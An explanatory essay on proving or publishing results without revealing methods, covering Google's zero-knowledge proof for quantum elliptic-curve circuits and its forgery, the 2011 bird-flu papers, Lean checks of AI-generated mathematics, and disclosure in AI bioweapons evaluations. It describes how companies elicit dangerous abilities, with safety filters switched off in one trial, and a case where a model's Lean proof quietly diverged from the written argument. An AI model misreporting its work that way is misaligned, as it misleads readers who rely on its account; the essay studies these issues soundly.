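The public statement for the first design is that Google has a circuit with this hash that adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs, using at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. For the second design, the limits are 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. The gate limits apply to the average across the test inputs, because some gates run only under certain conditions.

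Choosing this statement revealed a little about the method, for example that Google grouped the additions in a standard way that shortens the calculation. Babbush and colleagues judged that disclosing this would help nobody, since all recent work used the same technique.

### The parts that still rest on argument

Readers can get from one addition to the whole attack with a published formula. The attack handles the secret number 16 bits at a time, which leaves 28 additions after some standard savings. Each of them also needs three table lookups, at a cost of 2¹⁶ gates apiece. For the first design the total is

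28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates,

which is within the announced 90 million. The extra memory is 16 qubits, which brings 1,175 to 1,191. Any specialist can check this reasoning, although it lies outside the cryptographic proof.

The figures most newspapers reported are even further from what the proof covers. Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, nearly 20 times fewer than the earlier estimate of about nine million. They assumed that one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong, that each qubit connects to four neighbours on a flat chip, and that a particular design of error correction works at that scale. Hardware with more ambitious connections between qubits could lower the number towards 100,000, but nobody has demonstrated such connections in a superconducting device.

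The estimate of nine minutes also depends on assumptions about hardware, which a zero-knowledge proof about a circuit can't verify. If the machine's control system needs 10 microseconds to react and every Toffoli gate takes 1.5 times that long, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. The machine can do half the calculation before it receives a victim's public key, which leaves about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could in principle break a key while a payment was waiting. Machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms perform elementary operations 100 to 1,000 times more slowly, and the authors did not expect the first such machines to be fast enough.

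### What 9,024 tests can rule out

The circuit does not have to be right on every input, and the proof does not show that it is. Suppose it gives the wrong sum on a share *e* of all inputs. It will then pass 9,024 independent random tests with probability

(1 − e)⁹⁰²⁴

A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ of getting a perfect score. The probability is about 0.0001 if the circuit is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, and about 0.41 if it is wrong on 0.01%. A perfect score therefore almost rules out an error rate of 1%, but not one of 0.01%.

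Babbush and colleagues claimed only that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. They explained that Shor's algorithm tolerates mistakes, failing at most 1% of the time if 1% of the points are wrong. Errors accumulate over 28 additions, but an attacker whose first run failed could try again.

The probabilities above assume that the prover gets only one set of tests. But the 9,024 test inputs are derived from a hash of the circuit's bytes, so she can get a new set by changing the circuit in a way that doesn't affect its arithmetic, such as flipping a bit twice. She can repeat this in private until a version passes every test, and generate a proof only for that version. With an error rate of 0.1%, this would take about 8,300 tries on average, which a computer can manage. With an error rate of 1%, it would take more than 10³⁹, which is infeasible. Google's claim of 99% is therefore safe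 from this trick, but the perfect score isn't evidence of accuracy much above 99%.

Entrants in a later contest openly searched for a favourable set of tests. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how each entry could include a 48-bit number that changed its hash, and therefore its tests, but nothing else. The best circuit by late July had passed all 9,024 of its own tests but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 independently chosen inputs. At that error rate, a circuit would pass about one in 34 million sets of tests.

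A prover can give up this freedom by first publishing the hash of one circuit and then taking the test inputs from something she can't control, such as the following week's lottery numbers.

### The forged proof

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published its own zero-knowledge proof of a false claim, and Google's verification software accepted it. The claim was that the company had a circuit for point addition with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The real circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates and was not a valid quantum circuit. Trail of Bits had exploited memory-safety and logic errors in Google's checking program.

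The cryptography had worked as intended. It correctly proved that the checking program had run and accepted some hidden circuit. A claim of zero gates was bound to make readers suspicious, but the same errors would have let a forger claim almost any number. If the number had been believable, nobody could have told the forgery from a real advance by looking at the proof, and readers couldn't check the circuit because it was secret by design.

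Google corrected the errors, and Trail of Bits wrote that they did not affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits said it found the errors only because Google had published a well-documented simulator and instructions for generating the proof. Readers also need the checking program to know what the proof proves.

Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from one place to another. Readers no longer have to rely on quantum scientists' judgement of an unseen circuit, but they must rely on a programming language, a compiler, a proof system and the people who reviewed them. Babbush and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the outer layer of their proof depends on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind they were warning about could forge the proof.

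### Two months later

The idea behind Google's circuits stayed out of public view for two months after the announcement. On 1 June, a French researcher published his own circuits, which use slightly more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer gates. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains the design, and he released the code, so anyone can build and simulate the circuits. He followed the custom of earlier work in the field and left the arguments for secrecy to others.

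| Point-addition circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million | Proof and checking program |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million | Proof and checking program |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Design and code |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Design and code |
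| ECDSA.Fail, best score (26 July) | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Full circuit and its history |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted to the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Full circuit |

The contest, ECDSA.Fail, had begun two days earlier, on 30 May. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that its organiser, Eigen Labs, built it on checking software Google had made public. More than a hundred people took part with the help of AI agents. They shared every accepted circuit, and each entrant could start from the best one so far. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July it had fallen from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, more than 50% below Google's lower score of 2.993 billion.

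Long and colleagues caution that this does not establish that their circuit is better than Google's. The contest supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas the full attack has to look it up in a table using quantum memory. They built a version that does the lookup, and its score is about a third below Google's, even after allowing for errors. Google's figures are also upper limits, so its real circuits may need fewer resources than the public figures. Nobody outside Google can settle which circuit is better while Google's circuits remain secret.

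In a second paper from the contest, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of favourable tests by finalising their circuits before generating 100,000 fresh inputs. A repaired version with 1,419 qubits and about 1.36 million gates had no failures on another 100,000 inputs. This result is stronger evidence of accuracy than a perfect score on inputs derived from the circuit, though the researchers know of particular inputs on which the repaired version would still fail.

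The AI agents do not seem to have discovered Google's method on their own. Entries used the central idea only after Schrottenloher had published it, and agents then quickly improved on it. The contest was only days old and few people had joined, so it was a poor test of what agents could have found. Progress continued after the July cutoff, and one circuit used 813 qubits, although the contest's narrowest designs needed hundreds of millions of gates. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described an 893-qubit circuit that stays within Google's published limit on Toffoli gates.

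### Gidney's case for open publication

Craig Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher's circuits appeared. He planned to publish it as usual until others questioned whether he should. The proof was a compromise, which he readily accepted because he had always wanted to publish such a proof. On the day Schrottenloher's paper came out, Gidney congratulated him in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) and argued that researchers should go back to publishing openly.

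Gidney wrote that the team had not expected its secret to last the year, because it had already published the key idea in earlier papers. Adding points on a curve depends heavily on multiplication, and so does an unrelated quantum algorithm the team had worked on. Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025) had explained how to do the relevant arithmetic with less memory in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*. Those colleagues included Gidney, Babbush and others who co-wrote the March paper. Anyone who read both papers could combine them. Schrottenloher did so, and he credited the earlier work for the main idea.

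Even without that leak, Gidney would not have expected such a secret to last. Announcing a solution while refusing to share it attracts attention, and he thought that in a field as small as quantum computing, publicity could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. He described the contest as a direct consequence of the paper. Knowing that a solution exists also helps people find it, because they no longer wonder whether they are wasting their time. He recalled the student George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Finally, publishing a proof reveals who knows the secret, so if working quantum computers existed, criminals or governments would know whom to threaten.

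The first two objections apply to any credible announcement, but a proof makes them somewhat stronger because rivals can be sure that the solution is real. The dates are at least consistent with Gidney's view. The improvement stayed private for about ten months before the announcement, when outsiders did not know it existed, and for two months afterward. One weakness of this comparison is that the paper that revealed the key idea came out only in October 2025, several months into the first period. Other people were also working on the problem. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint on a related way of saving memory that appeared within days of Google's announcement, too soon to be a response to it.

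In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, published in *Scientific American*, Bischoff judged that Google's secrecy had "backfired". That is fair if the aim was to keep the design from attackers. Nobody had a machine that could run the circuits in 2026, so secrecy would have protected users only if it had lasted until such machines existed, and it lasted two months.

Babbush and colleagues also wanted to warn defenders with figures they could check, and the proof served that aim better. Defenders could verify limits on the main computing requirement two months before they had an open circuit to examine. Even so, Gidney considered the benefits negligible. Publishing the circuits in March would have supported the same warning more fully and let readers measure the error rate on as many inputs as they liked. The case for withholding would be stronger if a working quantum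 computer were close and the team had not already published most of the method.

Trail of Bits also questioned the appeal to embargoes, because an embargo ends with disclosure, and defenders then benefit from the technical details. A zero-knowledge proof can show defenders that a repair is urgent, but it does not replace eventually publishing those details.

### Warheads and undisclosed model weights

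Similar proofs are possible for physical objects. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one for arms control in *Nature*. An inspector wants to know whether an object a country offers for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country won't let anyone see the design. Their test compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, by sending neutrons through each into a bank of detectors.

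The raw counts would reveal the design, so the owner preloads each detector with a secret number of counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total. The inspector decides at random which bank of detectors goes behind which object, so the owner can't prepare a special bank for a fake. If both objects are genuine warheads, the inspector sees a featureless image, apart from random noise, and learns nothing about the design. A fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector still needs some other reason to believe that the reference warhead is real.

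An AI company could use a zero-knowledge proof to support a test score without releasing its model. Tobin South, Alexander Camuto and colleagues proposed such a system in 2024. The company publishes a hash of the weights and runs the model on a public set of questions inside a proof system. Anyone can then verify that the weights with that hash produced the score. Later proofs could show that the same weights produced the answers customers receive.

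The obstacle is that a proof has to cover every arithmetic step, which takes far more computing than running the model. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving every run in a 1,000-question test, with one run per question, would take about ten days if the proofs were done one after another. Newer systems may well be quicker, but the leading commercial models are probably much larger.

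A company could still train its model on the test questions beforehand, or test 50 models and publish a proof only for the best. The stall group's network is so small that a proof would take little computation, and the group could prove that the network, with its weights kept secret, correctly named 400 of 500 listed recordings. The proof would still be valid if the assistant who shakes gently had shaken all the soft toys in those recordings and the network had learned to recognize the gentle shaking instead of the toys.

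## Publishing results without methods

A zero-knowledge proof needs a statement that a computer can check. Most laboratory findings can't be put in that form, because no program can tell whether an experiment went as described. An author who wants to warn people about such a finding can instead publish her conclusions without her methods. In 2011, advisers to the US government asked two groups of influenza researchers to do this.

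### What a reader can do with a result alone

Suppose the fairground group publishes one sentence saying that a computer identified the contents of 400 out of 500 wrapped boxes from their sound. The stallholder can act on it the same day by lining his boxes with felt. If the claim turns out to be false, he has lost only the price of the felt.

An acoustics specialist can compare the sentence with what she already knows. If the stall stocks ten kinds of prize in equal numbers, guessing would get about 50 boxes right, so getting 400 right is a strong claim. She may also know that marbles and soft toys sound very different, which makes the claim easier to believe.

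She can also attempt the study herself, with her own boxes, microphone and network. If her network identifies 410 of 500 boxes, the original claim gains real support. If it identifies only 200, she learns little, because the group may have made a mistake or may just have had a better microphone, and she can't compare her method with theirs without a description of it.

Readers cannot find errors in a procedure that the paper does not describe. If an assistant shook all the soft toys gently, or a scoring script counted boxes from the training set, the published sentence would be the same and the error would never come to light.

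### Two papers on bird flu

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on biological research that could be misused, reviewed two unpublished papers. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between mammals. The natural virus had rarely passed between people, but more than half of the people known to have caught it had died.

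The board thought people should know the conclusion. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that scientists had been uncertain whether the virus could change in this way, and that the answer mattered to anyone preparing for a pandemic. But the board feared that the details would let others make a virus of this kind, so it unanimously recommended that both papers give their general conclusions and omit the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the work. The US government announced the request on 20 December 2011.

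The board could only advise, so the journals were free to refuse. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his response would depend on whether the government produced a clear plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who requested them. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating, for instance, could use the details to compare the viruses they found with those in the papers. Such a plan would let the journals publish the warning while limiting the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

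Meanwhile, the public had only the headline finding, which Fouchier had announced at a conference in September. Early press reports suggested a virus as deadly as natural H5N1 and as contagious as seasonal flu. In February 2012 he told a meeting in Washington that his virus spread less easily than those reports had implied and was less lethal to animals that caught it through the air. Newspaper readers had no data to correct the first impression themselves.

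### Why nobody could share the details selectively

US export controls, written for other purposes, complicated the sharing plan. They cover technical information as well as goods, but exempt research that its authors have published or intend to publish. An author who agreed to withhold some details could lose the exemption for them, and might then need a licence to email them to a laboratory in Vietnam or even to show them to a foreign colleague in Wisconsin. The rules therefore restricted sending details privately to a health ministry more than publishing them in a journal.

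The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in late April 2012.

If a US agency kept the full papers in order to distribute them, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the exemption for classified information did not cover this research. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government is supposed to classify basic research if national security requires control, and to leave other basic research unrestricted unless the law provides otherwise. Classifying the details would have shut out most of the foreign scientists who were supposed to receive them.

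Even without the legal obstacles, someone would have had to decide who qualified to receive the details and stop a long list of recipients in many countries from passing them on. In March 2012 the board still called a secure way to share such information essential, but acknowledged that many of the unsolved questions were legal.

### The reversal of March 2012

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups presented unpublished data, clarified several points and then revised their papers. The US government asked the board to review the papers again. At a meeting on 29 and 30 March, board members read the new versions, questioned the authors and considered a classified security briefing.

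The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

The majority now concluded that the papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The board would have to consider the matter again if the authors wanted to add information that would allow someone to make a virus with both properties. The majority also saw more benefit than before, because new evidence from the field suggested that the details might help officials recognise dangerous strains and choose vaccines. Other countries might also become less willing to cooperate if the United States appeared to be holding back information useful to public health.

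The six dissenters had read the same paper by Fouchier and thought it would be immediately useful to someone who wanted to misuse it. They believed his virus spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain it came from. They doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Watching for the mutations found in the laboratory might even distract officials from more important ones.

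The clarifications were one of several things that had changed since the autumn. Board members also had the field evidence and the security briefing, and nobody had found a workable way to share the details selectively. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they wanted. It is therefore hard to say how many of the twelve would have changed their minds because of the clarifications alone.

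The details mattered to the assessment, though, because both sides argued from them. If the journals had printed shortened papers in January, readers would have had the conclusions from the autumn but not the details they needed to join that argument. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after the request became public.

### Results that carry their own evidence

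Some results, like the factors of 8,051, are easy to check without knowing the method used to find them. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number, but he could not find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole reportedly spent "three years of Sundays" finding them. According to a well-known story, he went to the blackboard at a meeting in October 1903 and worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number, all without saying a word.

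Cole's result has *self-contained evidence*, meaning that a reader can check it using only what he published. The stall group's score of 400 out of 500 has *procedure-dependent evidence*, because it supports the claim only if the group recorded, labelled and scored its boxes properly. A reader can tell the two apart by imagining that the author lied about everything she did. Cole's multiplication would still be correct, but the stall group's score would be worthless, as would the conclusions of the bird flu papers and the scores that AI developers report for their models' dangerous abilities.

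An author can keep her method secret and still let everyone check her result if the evidence can be verified without the method. For example, if she published the factors of a number as large as those in real encryption keys, anyone could multiply them to confirm that they were correct. But readers would still have to take her word for how long the computation took and how well her technique would work on other keys.

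Publishing self-contained evidence can also be dangerous. A working attack on a piece of software proves that the flaw exists, but it also lets the reader exploit it. For the same reason, Google withheld its circuits for breaking elliptic-curve keys.

### What Lean checks

Mathematical proofs are usually self-contained, though a specialist may need months to read one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a proof in the language Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

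Lean lets an author write definitions, a theorem and its proof in a form a computer can follow. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from axioms and earlier results under fixed rules. An author who can't prove a step can type the word "sorry" in its place, and Lean will accept the rest with a warning. She can also add her own assumption as an axiom. Readers can tell Lean to list everything a theorem assumes, which exposes both shortcuts.

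The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another, the answer never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that *a* − *b* is never negative is therefore true for natural numbers in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. A formal theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing, like the statement that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square. A person has to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they match the manuscript's claim. That is often far less work than reading the proof.

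None of these checks requires access to the model. A reader can download the files and run Lean on her own computer, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. She still has to trust Lean's kernel, much as readers of Google's proof had to trust its checking program. A Lean file can contain commands that interfere with the normal check, so a cautious reader also runs the proof through a separate checker.

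### When the written proof differs from the checked one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, warn that a Lean proof does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x to 0 exposes the mistake, because the original expression gives 1 and the factored one gives −1. They told ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It corrected the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and Lean had accepted a proof of it, but the argument on paper was still wrong.

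Bastounis and his co-authors then examined a proof that OpenAI had announced on 8 September, a month before the 722 manuscripts. The proof was meant to show that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result. For another estimate, the Lean code establishes a different bound by a different argument.

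Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who hope to learn from the argument may spend weeks on a text that no computer has checked. They had already found the 166-page paper hard to read. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they believed the proof was correct but had so far learned very little from it.

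Lean can't check credit or novelty either. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that experts who read the paper said two of the most exciting results drew on recent work by others without properly citing it.

### The manuscripts without a Lean proof

More than half of the main results published in October still had no Lean proof in late November. The evidence for them is in the manuscripts, which specialists have to read. OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain errors.

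The first corrections came within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes. The error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A Lean proof can't contain such an error, because the kernel would reject the faulty step.

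Individual specialists did most of the outside checking reported by the end of November. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven were relevant, and just one had been checked in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expected errors, some of them possibly serious. He was concerned about the proofs that had not been checked in Lean.

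OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to release the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the panel had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the panel had not endorsed them.

Some manuscripts were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

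Keeping the model secret weakens the case for these manuscripts. Mathematicians often use an author's past work to decide whether a long, difficult proof is worth their time. If they knew, for example, that one in 20 of the model's proofs had failed under expert scrutiny, they would have some idea how far to trust one that nobody had read. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve, which the company said numbered in the thousands. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought it should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This staged release would have used the delay to check proofs rather than to watch for harm.

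### Claims about the model

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The company's advisory panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, but it withheld the prompts and the computing figures for individual problems.

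| Claim | Where the evidence lies | How outsiders can check it without the model |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a Lean proof is true | In the published files | Run Lean and compare the formal statement with the theorem |
| A theorem with only a written proof is true | In the manuscript | Read the proof, which may take months |
| The result is new | In earlier publications | Search for earlier work |
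| One prompt to one agent produced the paper | In OpenAI's records | They can't |
| The model solves a given share of hard problems | In OpenAI's records of every attempt | They can't |

Sutherland advised treating the claim about single prompts as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

His remark, which Engadget quotes, is about the model's ability, not the truth of the theorems. Even with access to the model, outsiders would need new problems to test it, because a later version could have learned the published answers. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had generated some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

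Self-contained evidence helps readers only if the author publishes it. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies much of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee said its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Until the committee releases the proof, other mathematicians can judge the claim only by what they already know and by OpenAI's record.

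## AI safety reports with details removed

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a *system card* or model report, which describes how the company tested the model for safety. Some of these tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each test, the company typically gives a score and its own conclusion about the risk. It often leaves out details such as the questions, the prompts, the grading rules or human experts' scores on the same test. The score, like the stall group's 400 out of 500, depends on the procedure used to produce it, so each missing detail makes it harder to judge.

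Some of the details removed from AI safety reports are dangerous. For example, a reader can learn something just from a question about making a weapon. But a company may also leave out a detail because it is commercially valuable or embarrassing, or because nobody thought to include it.

### One score, several explanations

Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined it along with the other chemical and biological tests in three companies' reports. Anthropic disclosed that the test had 33 questions about biological weapons and specific steps in making them, but did not publish an example. Readers therefore could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether a general summary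 would score as well as a detailed technical answer. A high score might mean that the model could guide someone through a difficult project, or only that it knew the kind of facts found in a good encyclopedia.

Readers can use the number of questions to work out how much a score could vary by chance, even if they can't see the questions. If a model would answer 70% of an endless supply of such questions correctly, its score on 33 of them could easily fall anywhere between about 54% and 86%.

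OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model shows how a test's format can mislead. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, in a version where each question has one right answer to pick. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so a reader who didn't know that the format mattered would have wrongly concluded that there had been no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between good models. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.

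Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. The expert scores came from published papers, so fear of misuse can't explain why the report omitted them.

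### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what companies should disclose about chemical and biological tests of this kind. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Details the standard asks for | What readers can't rule out without them |
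|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would raise or ease concern, and a sample question with an answer | The test measured something other than the ability that matters |
| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and who or what did the grading | A faulty key or a lenient grader produced the score |
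| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools used | The model scored low because it refused to answer or because testers prompted it badly |
| Performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | The score was a lucky or unlucky run |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the humans were recruited and tested, or another comparison | A student would have scored just as well |
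| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about the results | The company would have reached the same conclusion whatever the score |

Each STREAM criterion awards half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting a fuller one. The details must appear in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for human scores that readers could find in the paper that introduced the test. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company would earn full marks for a complete description of a useless test.

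McCaslin and colleagues offer companies two ways to handle hazardous details. The first is to print a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Their invented example asks for a laboratory procedure to enhance a trait of a pathogen, with the names of the trait and the pathogen removed. In the sample answer, a note replaces four steps and gives their length as about 600 words. Readers can see that the test requires long, specific answers without learning the procedure. The example also puts the question's difficulty at the 54th percentile of the test, near the middle.

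The second is attestation, in which the company gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report. The company then loses no points for withholding the details from the public. Readers have to trust the independent body, but it has no product to sell.

Reed and colleagues assessed the three reports from spring 2025 against the standard. The counts below include criteria that a report only partly met and exclude those that did not apply to the test.

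| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Between them, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, more than any single report did, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying each other. None of the reports included a sample question, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the risk.

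These figures need some caution. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose these three because they were among the most detailed available. All three assessors had also helped write the standard. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment and acknowledged that reasonable people could score some items differently. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

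Reed and colleagues could only guess why no company had printed a question. A company might worry about revealing something dangerous, or about *contamination*, in which test questions enter a later model's training data and the model learns the answers. A company with either worry could still print one question with the pathogen blacked out. Describing the prompts is harder, because a good technique for drawing out a model's abilities might help attackers and might also be worth money. Reed and colleagues recommended attestation for the prompts.

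### A trial with nothing dangerous to hide

By early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. That score doesn't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and published far more about their study than the three companies had about their tests.

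The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

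The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Anyone can check the statistics from those four numbers. If AI had no effect, four or more of the nine successes would fall in the AI group about 76% of the time. This is the P value of 0.759 that Hong and colleagues report, and it gives no sign that AI helped.

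The rest of the paper shows that this headline is weaker than it sounds, which a reader given only the two percentages could not have known. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping human cells alive, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

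Hong and colleagues also gave sceptics ways to check for manipulation. They registered the study's design before participants started, and the analysis plan before any of the analysts knew who had been in which group. They assigned people to groups using random numbers published by the US standards agency, and named in advance the moments from which they would take the numbers, so that they could not choose ones that suited them. After the laboratory work ended, but before they learned who had used AI, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. They disclosed this change and said that the supplies they gave participants had made the first target unrealistic.

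The researchers could publish so much because they had designed the study to avoid danger. Participants made a harmless virus that is often used in laboratories and can't copy itself without help. The tasks used unrelated materials, so the product of one did not lead to anything hazardous in the next. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the study's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, each had one representative on the board.

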